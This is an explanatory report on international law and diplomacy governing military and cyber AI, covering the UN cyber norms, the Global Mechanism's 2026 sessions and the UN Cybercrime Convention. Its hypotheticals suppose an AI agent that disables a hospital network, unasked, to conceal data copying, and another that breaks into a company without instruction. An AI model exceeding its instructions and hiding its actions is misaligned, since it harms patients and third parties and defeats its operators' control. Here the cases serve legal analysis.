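# International agreements that treat military and cyber AI as a shared risk

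## How states describe AI as a shared risk, and what makes a commitment binding

In international agreements on military and cyber AI, governments set out how they will use, or ought to use, artificial intelligence in war and in operations against computer networks. Many of these texts date from 2023 or later. The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on military AI on 24 December 2024, according to *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). A few of the agreements are treaties, but most are declarations that create no legal duty, and the wording does not always make clear which are which.

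Many of these texts describe the dangers of AI as risks that threaten every state, including rivals, and that states therefore have to manage together. This shared-risk framing requires little of the governments that use it, so what they have agreed to do or give up matters more. To work that out, readers need to know some terms and a little law.

### Military AI and cyber AI

Military AI covers a lot of ground. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* on the subject, from the International Committee of the Red Cross, the humanitarian body that promotes the law of armed conflict, include logistics and surveillance alongside weapons. Four uses matter most for the agreements:

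- Decision support is software that sifts large amounts of data for officers. A program that scans hours of drone footage and marks every vehicle on a road is an example.
- Targeting software goes a step further and proposes what to strike. It might match phone locations against surveillance images and put a building on a list for an officer to approve.
- An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action, like a ship's gun that detects an incoming missile and fires at it. Armed forces already use such weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians and often with a person supervising, according to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026).
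- Command systems carry information up and orders down. One could merge reports from scattered units into a single map and recommend which unit should respond to an attack.

A cyber operation uses computer networks to spy on, disrupt or damage another party's systems. AI can find the flaw that lets an attacker in, for instance by reading the source code of a mail server. It can also automate the attack, trying that flaw on thousands of servers without anyone typing commands. Defenders can use AI too, for instance to monitor a hospital's network and cut off a machine that suddenly starts copying patient files. A ban on flaw-finding tools is hard to write because attackers and the engineers who repair the flaws can use the same tools.

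### A race, or a danger in common

Governments describe the danger of military and cyber AI in two ways. One treats AI as a race in which the danger is falling behind, because AI lets forces see, decide and strike faster and so gives the first state to adopt it the upper hand. The other treats the technology itself and the rush to adopt it as dangerous to every state, including the one in the lead.

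The fullest collection of both is the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025), a report by the Secretary-General. It summarises replies that 31 states had sent by April 2025, China and Russia among them, though not the United States. The states named speed as a chief advantage of AI and scale as another, a "force multiplier". They also listed what could go wrong:

- Accidents: systems malfunction, pick the wrong target, or fail because an enemy has tampered with their data, and operators trust them too much to notice.
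- Escalation: faster operations leave less time to decide, so a misreading or a technical fault can turn into fighting that neither government wanted.
- Proliferation: the capabilities spread, including to armed groups, and no multilateral framework controls weapons that incorporate AI.

Escalation is the clearest case of a risk that rivals share. If two navies have warning systems that react to each other within seconds, a false alarm on one ship could set off a response from the other before any officer can telephone, and it would hardly matter whose software was better. UN Secretary-General António Guterres described AI as a shared risk to the Security Council in December 2024, warning that each moment without international guardrails "increases the risk for us all" (UN Geneva, *Humanity's fate can't be left to algorithms, UN chief tells Security Council*, 2024).

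A government can sincerely warn that military AI is a shared risk and still compete to field it first. Suppose two rivals can each field a targeting system a year early by skipping half the tests. A state that does so alone gains an edge, but if both do, neither gains an edge and both operate systems that may misfire. Each may still skip the tests, because the worst position is to be the only careful one. On this view, the race itself adds to the shared risk. *Submission to the UNSG on Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, from the Canadian peace research institute Project Ploughshares, argues that geopolitical competition makes armed forces more likely to use AI in settings it does not suit.

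In a reply to the United Nations, Argentina described AI as both a shared risk and a valuable tool of national defence. It listed dangers that states must address "collectively" and asked for "verifiable safeguards", but opposed "general or premature regulations" that would limit the independent development of defensive technology.

States can also have self-interested reasons to mix the two. Some respondents urged states not to seek "absolute military advantage" through AI, and some warned against discriminatory export controls. A state that is behind in the technology loses little by supporting the first demand and may gain from the second. Shared-risk language alone is therefore weak evidence that a government will accept limits on itself.

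The kind of limit an agreement sets also matters. A state benefits from testing its own software and training its own operators whatever its rivals do, so an agreement on testing and training alone covers only what would be prudent anyway. Giving up a weapon, or slowing down a decision to fire, looks like a disadvantage unless rivals do the same. Before accepting such limits, a state needs some reason to believe that its rivals are also restraining themselves, and legal force is one thing that might provide it.

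### The ladder of legal force

Diplomats use the word "instrument" for any agreed text whose legal force they want to leave open. The main kinds can be ranked roughly from strongest to weakest.

| Instrument | What it obliges | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Its parties must perform what it requires | Legal responsibility; injured states may take countermeasures |
| Protocol | The same, for states that join the protocol itself | The same |
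| General Assembly resolution | Nothing by itself, though it can be evidence of a wider rule | Criticism, unless the act also breaks existing law |
| Political declaration | Nothing in law; it is a promise | Criticism and lawful unfriendly acts |
| Norm, in the UN cyber sense | Nothing in law; it is a standard of expected conduct | Criticism and lawful unfriendly acts |
| Unilateral statement | Usually nothing, unless the state meant to bind itself | Usually criticism; legal responsibility if the statement was binding |

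The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets the rules on treaties. It defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, "whatever its particular designation", so a treaty need not have the word in its title. Where a treaty requires ratification, a state that has signed becomes a party only once it has ratified and the treaty has entered into force. Until then, it must not defeat the treaty's purpose, unless it makes clear that it will not join. A party must carry out the treaty in good faith and cannot use its domestic law as an excuse for not doing so. States that are not parties have no obligations under the treaty.

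If a treaty has no exit clause, a party generally cannot withdraw unless all the others consent, the parties meant to allow withdrawal, or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. In the last two cases, it must give at least twelve months' notice. A material breach by one party can entitle others to suspend the treaty. Under the Convention, this does not apply to provisions that protect people in humanitarian treaties, so each side must still follow them even if the other commits crimes.

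A protocol is a treaty attached to another treaty, and it needs its own ratifications. In its advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice (1996) considered a protocol in which nuclear powers promise not to use those weapons against members of the South Pacific nuclear-free zone. China and Russia were parties, but China and the Soviet Union had each reserved a right to reconsider. France, Britain and the United States had signed in March 1996 but not yet ratified. A binding text can therefore leave states considerable freedom, and a count of treaties is incomplete without their ratifications and reservations.

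The International Court of Justice held in the same opinion that General Assembly resolutions are not binding but "may sometimes have normative value". They can serve as evidence of customary law, the unwritten rules that arise when states follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. To decide whether a resolution is such evidence, judges look at its content and how the Assembly adopted it. Since 1961 the Assembly had repeatedly passed resolutions, by large majorities, declaring the use of nuclear weapons illegal. The Court still found no customary rule against their use, partly because several of the resolutions drew substantial numbers of negative votes and abstentions, and partly because the nuclear states continued to practise deterrence.

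Whether a declaration is legally binding depends on what its participants intended. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, is drafting conclusions on the subject, and Fife (2026), in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*, presented the first five in June 2026. A clause saying that a text is not legally binding is "normally sufficient" to establish that it isn't, though other provisions may contradict it. Without such a clause, one has to weigh all the signs of intent together, case by case, and the text's label is not decisive on its own. Word choice is one of these signs. In its comments to the Commission, the United States quoted a treaty-law textbook on the practice of using "shall" in treaties and "will" in texts that are only political.

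A state that breaks a non-binding declaration faces limited consequences. Mathias Forteau, who leads the United Nations commission's work on non-binding agreements, wrote in 2024 that doing so does not make a state legally responsible. Other states therefore cannot respond with countermeasures, which are acts that would be illegal if they were not a response to another state's illegal act, such as suspending a trade treaty. They can still take unfriendly but lawful steps, such as expelling diplomats or ending aid. Participants can revoke a non-binding agreement at any time, although Forteau leaves open whether good faith rules out doing so arbitrarily.

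Declarations can still influence states. The Congressional Research Service's *International Law and Agreements* notes that non-binding texts may carry "significant moral and political incentives for compliance". A rule can also be binding even if nobody will enforce it. Oyarzabal (2024), a member of the Commission, points out that a text is non-binding because of its political or domestic character, not because it lacks a way to bring a claim. A treaty that no court can apply is therefore still a treaty, though it may change behaviour less than a declaration that powerful states police.

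A unilateral statement, the weakest form of commitment, is usually just policy, which the next government can drop. But if a state speaks publicly and clearly means to bind itself, its statement can create a legal obligation without a treaty. In 1974, the International Court of Justice held that France was legally bound by its public promises to stop nuclear tests in the atmosphere.

### The law that applies already

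The UN Charter's rules on the use of force already apply to attacks planned by software. They forbid force against another state's territory or independence, except in self-defence against an armed attack or through action by the Security Council. The International Court of Justice said in *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996) that these rules apply to any use of force, "regardless of the weapons employed".

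International humanitarian law governs how the parties to an armed conflict fight. They must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain, and take precautions to spare civilians. They may not use weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. The International Court of Justice held that the fundamental rules bind every state, whether or not it has ratified the treaties that contain them. HCSS's *Applying International Law to AI in the Military Domain* (2025), an expert note from a Dutch research centre, finds no significant opposition to the view that this law covers AI.

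Humanitarian law is difficult to apply to AI. A commander decides whether civilian harm would be excessive, and the rules do not specify how much of that work a program may do. The Secretary-General's report to the United Nations treats such questions as unresolved and records the view that humanitarian law does not categorically prohibit AI. Existing law therefore restricts how an armed force uses an AI system much more than whether it may build one. Humanitarian law also applies only in armed conflict, so it does not cover most of the spying and intrusion that states carry out over networks in peacetime.

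One rule that applies from the design stage is Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. It requires each party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Each state does its own review and need not publish the result, and no outside body checks it. The United States never ratified the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy. AI makes these reviews harder because an update can change how a system behaves after lawyers have approved it, and because lawyers disagree about whether software that only advises a commander counts as a means of warfare.

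### Five questions to ask of a text

With that background, five questions get most of the way through any of these agreements:

1. Who is committed?
2. What act does the text require or forbid?
3. What legal force does it have?
4. How can others check compliance? (The usual term is verification.)
5. What does a breach cost?

In *Pathways to Action*, the 2026 text of the REAIM summits on responsible military AI, the participants "invite all stakeholders, as applicable" to take the actions listed in the paragraphs that follow. The stakeholders include companies and universities as well as states. One of the actions is "Conduct legal reviews of weapons, means, and methods of warfare enabled by AI", which reads like an order when quoted alone. But the invitation has no legal force and doesn't commit any particular stakeholder to conduct the reviews.

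Conducting a review is a concrete act, whereas in a neighbouring line states are asked only to "consider" risk assessments. But the sentence ties the reviews to each state's existing international obligations and national procedures. A party to Additional Protocol I must already conduct reviews under Article 36, so for that state the sentence is only a reminder. A state outside the protocol can follow whatever procedure it already has.

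The REAIM text suggests that states voluntarily share their review methods where national security allows. A rival would then learn how a state conducts reviews, but not whether it reviewed a given weapon or what it concluded. A state that skipped a review would face no legal consequences under the REAIM text. If it were a party to Additional Protocol I, it would breach Article 36, as it would have if the summit had never happened.

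## The United Nations norms on state cyber operations

Every member state of the United Nations has agreed to be guided by eleven norms on how states should behave towards one another's computer networks. The norms are voluntary, and since they date from 2015, they don't mention AI. They are still the closest thing to common rules for when one state uses AI to attack another's networks. They may also matter outside the cyber field, and Lopez Conte (2026), in *From Cyberspace to AI*, looks to them for lessons for future talks on military AI.

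### From expert groups to a permanent body

The UN calls this field ICT security, where ICT stands for "information and communications technologies". Russia put it on the General Assembly's agenda with a draft resolution in 1998. *Unpacking Open Ended Working Group on ICT Security Existing and potential threats* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, treats this as the start of the debate.

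For years the work fell to groups of governmental experts, which are small committees of officials from selected states. The UN has set up six since 2003, according to its *OEWG zero draft* (2021), and four agreed on a report. The 2015 group, which wrote the norms, had members from 20 states. Savage's *2015 GGE Norms* lists the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France and Israel among them. The United States had already been promoting several of the norms, as Grigsby noted at the time in *The 2015 GGE Report*.

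Twenty states could not commit the other UN members to the report, so the General Assembly took it up in resolution 70/237. All members agreed by consensus to "be guided" by the report in their use of ICTs, which is a weaker commitment than agreeing to comply with it.

Later talks moved to open-ended working groups, which any member state can join. The first finished in 2021. The second ran from 2021 to 2025 under Burhan Gafoor of Singapore and worked by consensus, so it could adopt a text only if no state objected. On 11 July 2025 it adopted its last report, published as the United Nations' *Final report of the open-ended working group* (2025). The report contains no new norms. Its main achievement is an agreement among states to replace the temporary groups with a permanent body, the Global Mechanism. The General Assembly endorsed the plan in resolution 80/16.

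### The norms that bear most on AI-enabled attacks

Six of the eleven matter most here. The letters are the ones the United Nations (2015) gave them in the expert group's report.

- **Critical infrastructure (f).** A state should not conduct or knowingly support ICT activity that intentionally damages critical infrastructure, or otherwise impairs its use in serving the public. The norm covers only activity "contrary to its obligations under international law". Each state decides which of its own infrastructure is critical.
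- **Territory (c).** States should not knowingly allow others to use their territory for internationally wrongful acts using ICTs. In law, an internationally wrongful act is a breach for which some state is responsible. Read strictly, the norm therefore leaves out a criminal gang that works for no government.
- **Help on request (h).** A state should respond to appropriate requests for help from another state whose critical infrastructure is under attack. It should also respond to appropriate requests to curb such attacks when they come from its own territory. No state has to be behind the attack.
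- **Supply chains (i).** States should take reasonable steps to keep the supply chain sound, so that buyers can trust ICT products. They should also try to prevent the spread of malicious tools and the use of harmful hidden functions, such as a secret way into a router.
- **Vulnerabilities (j).** States should encourage people to report flaws in software responsibly, and should share information about remedies.
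- **Emergency response teams (k).** These are the technicians who handle cyber incidents for a country or an organisation. States should not harm the systems of another state's authorised teams, or use their own teams for malicious activity abroad.

Under the other five norms, states should cooperate on ICT security, consider all relevant information after an incident, help one another prosecute criminal and terrorist use of ICTs, respect human rights online, and protect their own critical infrastructure.

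In the 2025 United Nations report, states reaffirmed that the norms do not seek to restrict any action that international law otherwise allows. A government accused of breaching a norm can therefore answer that its operation was legal, and the dispute then becomes one about what international law forbids.

### A hospital attack from state A

Suppose an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out multi-step tasks by itself, is running on servers in state A. It finds a flaw in the patient-record software of a hospital in state B and uses it to break in and disable the hospital's network. Doctors lose access to test results, and ambulances have to go to other hospitals. What A should have done depends heavily on who launched the agent and what A's government knew.

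If A's own intelligence service launched the attack, norm (f) is the obvious norm to apply. B first has to show that the attack broke international law. In an armed conflict B has a good case, because humanitarian law protects medical services. In peacetime B would probably invoke its own sovereignty or the rule against intervening in another state's affairs, which forbids coercion. B could cite Costa Rica, which told a UN meeting in July 2026 that a cyber operation can be legally significant when it causes a loss of function. A could answer with New Zealand's observation at the same meeting that states have not settled when a cyber operation becomes coercive.

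The other difficulty is intent. Suppose the service told the agent to copy patient records, and the agent shut down the network without being told to, in order to conceal the copying. State A could reply that it never intended any damage. The wording of norm (f) is ambiguous here, because "intentionally" clearly qualifies "damages" but may not qualify "otherwise impairs". The 2025 report does not settle whether a state is responsible for software that goes beyond its instructions.

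Suppose instead that criminals in A launched the agent without the government's involvement. A has violated norm (c) only if it knew about the attack. The last expert group did not expect states to monitor all activity on their networks (United Nations, 2021). South Africa argued in July 2026 that a state must take reasonable steps once another state has notified it of harmful activity. On that view, A's responsibility starts roughly when B notifies it. This approach worked tolerably for intrusions that lasted weeks, but an agent that finishes within an hour may leave A nothing to stop. A could still preserve the logs and shut down the servers before the next attack.

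Norm (h) suits this version better, because B does not have to prove that any state was responsible. B can ask A to cut off the servers, and can ask A or anyone else for technicians. But the request must be "appropriate", A decides whether it is, and the norm sets no deadline.

Whether A has gone against the remaining norms depends on details. If A's agencies already knew about the flaw and had kept it for their own use, that is hard to reconcile with norm (j), but states need only "encourage" reporting to observe that norm. A could arguably do so by running a reporting scheme for private researchers while keeping quiet about its own discoveries. If the flaw was a back door that A had persuaded the software's maker to install, A has acted against norm (i). Norm (i) also covers the spread of malicious tools, though an agent built on a general-purpose model may not count as one. If A's service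 had the agent attack B's national response team while the team was trying to restore the hospital, A has acted against norm (k).

B may never find out which version is true. It sees traffic from servers in A, but the operator could be in a third country, paying for the servers with a stolen card, and the company that trained the model could be in a fourth. Investigators often rely on a group's habits, such as how it writes code or what hours it works, and an agent may show few of these. Even if B traces the machine, it must still connect the attack to A's government to hold A legally responsible, and no international body exists to judge the evidence. Cuba complained in July that without an impartial mechanism, states can easily manipulate findings about where an attack came from. Cuba has its own reasons for saying so, but B would indeed be judging its own case.

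### The directory of contact points

When a state cannot tell what happened, it helps to be able to ask. Confidence-building measures are practical steps that lower the chance of one state misreading another, and the working group agreed on eight voluntary ones. Most involve exchanging national strategies, training, or experience in protecting infrastructure. Only one has a working mechanism, a global directory of contact points that opened on 9 May 2024.

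Each participating state nominates diplomatic and technical contacts. Every six months the UN Secretariat sends a "ping" to check that they can be reached. In March 2025 the chair held four days of simulation exercises so that officials could practise using the directory. The Secretariat has also drafted a template message. States asked to keep its use voluntary, so that filling in a form would not slow down an urgent call, and agreed that technical requests should be factual and objective. More than 115 of the UN's 193 members had joined by July 2025, according to a speech by the UN's disarmament chief summarised in Digital Watch's *Opening of the session* (2025).

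In the hospital case, B's technical contact would send A's technical contact the addresses of the servers and the time of the attack, and B's diplomat would ask whether A's government knew anything about it. If A replied within the hour that it had no part in the attack and had shut the servers down, B's leaders would have a reason to hold back. But A has no duty to reply, and B cannot use the directory to check whether A is telling the truth.

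At the July 2026 plenary (a United Nations transcript covers the second half of 22 July), the European Union described the directory as a fallback for states that have no other channel. South Korea warned against misuse, and Tonga, speaking for the Pacific island states, asked others to remember how little capacity small states have. A country with three cyber officials could spend its week answering requests. Russia wants to develop the directory further. It also proposed cyber exercises for developing countries under UN auspices, according to *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) by NAIIS, a Russian association for information security.

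The directory is probably the part of this process where practice best matches the language of shared risk. Rivals use the same list, and a false accusation could hurt either side. Joining also requires very little of states, since they do not have to give up any operation they might want to carry out.

### The Global Mechanism in 2026

The new body works in five-year cycles, each ending in a review conference (Global Partners Digital, 2026). Every year it holds one week of plenary meetings and one week of thematic group meetings. It kept the consensus rule.

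At the organisational session on 30 and 31 March 2026, states elected Egriselda López, El Salvador's ambassador to the UN, as chair for 2026 and 2027. Russia objected to how the UN had handled her nomination, though not to López herself, according to Digital Watch's *1st meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism* (2026). Iran contested the draft agenda. States agreed on an agenda only when the first substantive plenary opened in New York on 20 July.

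The plenary ran until 24 July and covered threats, norms, international law, confidence-building and help for states with little capacity. UNIDIR's *GM summaries*, which UNIDIR prepared with AI tools and then checked, describe how the chair set up the two thematic groups:

| Group | Topic | Co-facilitators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Emerging ICT threats and the effects of technological developments on critical infrastructure | Australia and Egypt |
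| 2 | Basic capacities for protecting critical infrastructure and implementing the framework | Malaysia and the Netherlands |

The groups can send draft recommendations to the plenary, which can adopt them only by consensus. Even the appointment of the groups' co-facilitators caused friction. Nicaragua and Venezuela were among the states that raised the issue, and some argued that all members should have elected or approved the co-facilitators.

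States argued for longer about who may attend. Any state can object to the accreditation of a company, university or charity, and states objected to several applicants. Britain regretted that these objections had kept out experts from the University of Exeter, whose scholars had published a handbook to help states write positions on how international law applies to cyber operations. Some states replied that the agreed procedure allows objections and that objections keep politics out of the discussions. Excluding such experts is a practical loss for discussions of AI, because companies and universities hold much of the knowledge about what current models can do.

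### The dispute over a treaty

Russia wants to replace the voluntary norms with binding ones. With several co-sponsors, it has submitted the concept of a UN convention on international information security. Russia defended the idea in a debate on 22 July, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026). China called the Russian text "a very good basis for discussion", and Iran noted it as a possible contribution. Cuba, Venezuela and Algeria also spoke in favour of a binding instrument.

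Russia argues that only legal obligations can guarantee compliance and remove differences of interpretation. Iran added that states had just negotiated the UN Convention against Cybercrime, suggesting that they would not have done so if existing law were enough. But a treaty on prosecuting criminals does not show a gap in the law on what states may do to each other.

Algeria made the better case for a treaty. Unlike Cuba and Venezuela, which deny that existing law applies automatically in cyberspace, Algeria accepts that it applies in full, including humanitarian law. But it argues that fast attacks that are hard to attribute require "legal clarity and certainty, not interpretative ambiguity". It also said that if states could agree on eleven norms, they should be able to write binding rules. The hospital example gives Algeria's position some support, because the content of norm (f) comes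 from international law, and states disagree about what that law forbids.

The United States rejected the idea outright, telling the meeting that it "will not support language suggesting new binding obligations are required" and that reopening the legal debate would be "a stalking horse for treaty-making". It wants states to implement the eleven norms they already have. The European Union described international law as fit for purpose and counted over 100 states that have published their views on it, alone or in groups. South Korea and Israel also see no need for a new instrument, and Ukraine opposes new rules, whether binding or not. Ireland sees gaps in states' shared understanding of the law but no clear evidence of significant gaps in the law itself, so it considers a treaty premature.

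These positions are reasonable in that the UN Charter and humanitarian law already forbid many of the worst attacks, and a government that ignores them would probably ignore a new treaty too. France made this point, with Russia's war on Ukraine in mind, when it regretted that the treaty's strongest supporters were violating existing law. Years of negotiation might also make matters worse for a while, if a state accused of an attack could cite the talks as proof that no rule existed yet.

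Negotiating also takes staff and time, which is hardest on small states. Kiribati sent three people to New York, one of whom would have to draft its legal position on top of their other work. It said that after it had spent three years in the cybercrime negotiations, "our networks at home were not one day better defended". Kiribati does not oppose a treaty, but like the other Pacific island states, it wants help applying existing law first. Brazil sees no contradiction between existing law and a later treaty, while Cameroon and Malawi would consider a treaty if states found real gaps in the law.

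Russia told the same meeting that it would reject a checklist for implementing the norms if the checklist became a form of reporting by some states to others. But a treaty without reporting would be nearly as hard to check as the norms are now. Making norm (f) binding would give B a legal claim against A, though B would still have to prove who sent the agent.

The states that consider existing law sufficient disagree with other states, and sometimes with each other, about what it contains. Switzerland, speaking for 33 states, regretted that the 2025 report had no explicit language on humanitarian law. Israel also opposes a treaty, but warned against presuming that rules from the physical world apply to data and networks. Cuba fears that applying humanitarian law would let states treat a cyberattack as an armed attack and respond with force. The Swiss group, the European Union and the Red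 Cross answer that limits on how people fight do not make fighting legal. They are right about the purpose of humanitarian law, but their answer does not settle when a cyberattack justifies self-defence, which is a question for the UN Charter.

In the 2025 report, the two sides compromised on a sentence that provides for considering whether gaps exist and notes that states might develop more binding obligations "if appropriate". Iran reads the mandate as a promise to discuss a treaty, while opponents can say that the time is not appropriate. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT security* concludes that states have continued their old disagreement in a permanent venue, where the consensus rule gives each of them a veto in practice. The Mechanism cannot recommend a treaty as long as Washington holds its position. A determined objector can also block the Swiss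 group's language on humanitarian law.

### What states have agreed about AI

AI appears in two paragraphs of the 2025 United Nations report, both in the chapter on threats. States recorded the following:

- Technologies are "neutral in and of themselves", and AI is expanding opportunities for development.
- The changing properties of AI and other new technologies could create both vulnerabilities and security solutions.
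- Large language models and other generative models have "reduced barriers to entry" for malicious activity, including through AI-generated malware and deepfakes.
- AI systems, and the data used to train them, need to be safe and secure.
- Data protection and data security matter more as AI and other technologies gather more data.

The wording on malicious use is a little weaker than the rest because it opens with "It was also noted", while in the surrounding sentences states note or underscore something. The report's chapters on norms, international law and confidence-building do not mention AI, and neither do any of its recommendations.

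The two paragraphs treat AI mainly as a way for unskilled people to carry out attacks. They do not cover states' own use of AI in cyber operations, or agents that act without a person approving each step, so a government could use AI agents in every cyber operation it runs without contradicting the report. They also do not address whether a state should keep a human in control of such an operation, or what the companies that build the models should do.

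Delegates went further in July 2026, but only in speeches. UNIDIR reports that France, Japan and Brazil were among those who described AI in the threats debate as a force multiplier that automates the search for vulnerabilities and speeds up attacks. Pakistan spoke of "AI-accelerated cyber warfare" and wanted states to put healthcare, energy and water strictly off-limits in peace and war, according to a UN transcript of 21 July. That would remove the escape clause in norm (f). There was also a request that the Mechanism avoid duplicating other UN talks on AI governance.

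The Red Cross, which has no vote, warned on 21 July that AI in cyber operations could lead to indiscriminate attacks and uncontrolled escalation. The next day it called on states to consider whether existing law provides enough protection against "increasingly autonomous ICT capabilities" or whether additional limits are needed. States' answers may not match their positions in the treaty dispute, because a state could think the law is adequate for human hackers and still doubt that it is adequate for AI agents.

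The first thematic group is well suited to take up that question because its topic includes the effects of new technology on critical infrastructure. Both groups are due to meet for the first time from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to UNODA.

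## The United Nations Convention against Cybercrime

In July, Iran cited the United Nations Convention against Cybercrime as a sign that existing law falls short. States that ratify the treaty are legally bound to criminalize hacking and some related acts, and to help one another investigate them. The treaty puts almost no limit on what governments do to each other's networks, and it is not yet in force.

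### From a Russian draft to Hanoi

The Council of Europe already had a cybercrime treaty, the Budapest Convention of 2001. Russia helped prepare it but was the only Council member that never signed, according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’*. Lawfare recounts that Russia objected to one provision, which it said weakened a state's control over evidence on its own territory.

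Russia presented its own draft in 2016, at a forum in St Petersburg held under the auspices of its security service, the FSB. It brought a text to the UN in 2017, and in December 2019 the General Assembly called for a new convention. China, Iran and India joined Russia in pushing for a long list of extra offences, including speech that promotes extremism or threatens national security. According to Just Security, an online law journal, they failed, and a coalition of democracies largely determined the outcome.

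*The final call* (Walker and Oliveira, 2024) reports that Iran called votes on deleting human rights safeguards at the last session, in August 2024, and lost them all. At the same session, the Russian Federation (2024) complained that the draft left out "the most dangerous types of crimes", chiefly terrorism and extremism. The General Assembly still adopted the convention by consensus on 24 December 2024. The convention drew 72 signatures at the signing conference in Hanoi in October 2025, a number that Tennant, writing for a research network on organised crime, calls unexpectedly high.

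### Who has joined

By 4 December 2026 the convention had 96 signatures and three ratifications, according to Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*. The Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* lists the three as Qatar, Azerbaijan and Viet Nam. The convention takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification.

Russia, China and the European Union all signed the treaty in Hanoi on 25 October 2025, the day it opened for signature. Russia planned to put it to its parliament by the end of 2026 and to ratify with reservations. Two-thirds of the EU's member states have also signed, and the European Commission has proposed that the EU itself become a party. India signed on 25 September 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. The BRICS group, to which Russia, China and India belong, supports the treaty.

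The United States has not signed the treaty. *The UN Cybercrime Treaty* (2025), a memo from the Washington think tank FDD, argues that Moscow could use the treaty's vague terms to press the United States into helping it.

### What parties must do

Eleven articles of the convention list what each party must make a crime. The European Commission's *Annex 3 to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) reproduces the full text. The first articles cover breaking into computers, intercepting private data, damaging data and seriously hindering a system. The others cover hacking tools, forgery, fraud, child sexual abuse material, grooming, sharing intimate images without consent, and laundering the proceeds. Domestic law sets the exact definition of each crime and the defences to it.

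Parties must also give their authorities powers to:

- order people and companies to preserve data or hand it over;
- search computers and seize what is on them;
- record who is communicating with whom, in real time;
- intercept the content of messages, for serious offences that each state chooses.

Except for interception, these powers apply to electronic evidence of any crime, not just hacking. The duty to help other states is slightly narrower and covers the listed offences and electronic evidence of any "serious crime", meaning one with a maximum sentence of at least four years.

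Much of the UN convention resembles the Budapest Convention, which had 82 parties, including the United States, in June 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). Fidler (2025), in *Procedure as Substance in the UN Cybercrime Convention*, finds the two treaties similar in substance and different in procedure. Both require powers of real-time interception, and both let a state refuse a request that looks like political persecution. One procedural difference is that a state outside the Council of Europe needs an invitation to join the Budapest Convention, while any state can join the UN treaty and vote on later additions to it.

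### A break-in by an AI agent

The convention does not mention AI, but it does not need to, because its offences apply whatever technology is used (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026, *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*). For example, they could cover a man in state A who tells an AI agent to break into a haulage company in state B, lock its files and demand a ransom.

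| What happens | Article | How it fits |
|---|---|---|
| The agent gets into the company's server | 7 | Access "without right", which the man intended |
| It locks the customer files | 9 | Altering or suppressing data; a state may require serious harm |
| The dispatch system stops and the lorries stay in the yard | 10 | Serious hindering of a system |
| The company pays | Perhaps 13 | Loss of property through interference with a system, for dishonest gain; no article names extortion |
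| A friend passes the money through other accounts | 17 | Laundering, if the friend knows where it came from |

The man cannot blame the agent, since he told it to do all this. The case is harder if he asks it only to find out what the company charges its biggest customers, and it breaks in without being told to. All these offences require intent, and he could say he expected it to search the web. A prosecutor might reply that he knew what such agents tend to do, but domestic law determines whether that amounts to intent. Parties may pass stricter laws than the treaty requires. If they don't, a break-in that nobody intended may not be a crime under the treaty.

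Suppose the man did order the attack, and B's police want the agent's logs from a hosting company in A. If both states are parties, each must have a contact point staffed day and night. B's police ask A's contact point to have the logs preserved. A may refuse only on a few grounds, such as a threat to its sovereignty or security, or signs of persecution. Otherwise, A must have the logs preserved for at least 60 days while B prepares a formal request for their contents.

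B can also ask for the man's extradition if the act is a crime in both countries. Many states do not extradite their own citizens. If A refuses only because the man is its citizen, it must submit the case to its own prosecutors if B asks.

The convention is much firmer than the voluntary UN norm on helping a state under attack, and a state that refuses legal assistance must give reasons. But its procedure is designed to catch people after an attack, so it would not stop a fast AI agent.

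### Builders and suppliers of models

Article 11 covers people who make, sell or supply a program "designed or adapted primarily" for breaking into or damaging computers, if they intend someone to use it that way. A general-purpose model that can find flaws in code falls outside the article, because crime is not its main purpose and its developer does not normally intend anyone to use it for crime. Someone who strips the safeguards from a downloadable model, retrains it for break-ins and sells it to criminals probably meets both conditions.

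A state can opt out of Article 11 entirely for programs. The only part it must keep is the ban on supplying passwords and other access credentials. Azerbaijan has used some of this freedom and will prosecute only cases that result in serious harm, treating minor ones as lesser violations.

Parties to the convention must make companies liable for taking part in the offences it lists, and must punish accomplices who act intentionally. But the treaty does not require developers to test a model for hacking ability, restrict who may use it or report misuse. It is more likely to affect AI companies as holders of evidence, since the authorities could order one to hand over what a suspect typed to an AI agent.

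Russia and China want to go further in a supplementary protocol, which the General Assembly asked negotiators to prepare when it adopted the convention. Russia's draft covers the criminal use of AI, along with other offences ranging from arms trafficking to extremism. China would criminalize intentionally spreading false information with AI, Anjum and Abdalla report. China also proposes possible liability for providers of advertising, payment services and technical support that "should have known" criminals were using them. That is much easier to prove than intent, and a court could conceivably apply it to a company that rents out an AI agent.

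The EU, Britain, Norway and New Zealand want evidence of a gap in the law before they add offences. The United States considers a protocol premature because the convention itself is untested, according to Digital Watch's *UN Cybercrime Convention Protocol talks reveal competing visions*. Talks open in Vienna on 18 January 2027, according to Antipov (2026) in *Нейросети и игровые чаты под прицелом ООН*. The convention needs 60 parties before they can consider adopting a protocol, so binding offences on AI are probably years away.

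### Why it leaves states' own operations alone

The convention contains no military exclusion. It hardly needs one, because it requires parties to pass laws, investigate and cooperate, but does not prohibit them from hacking each other.

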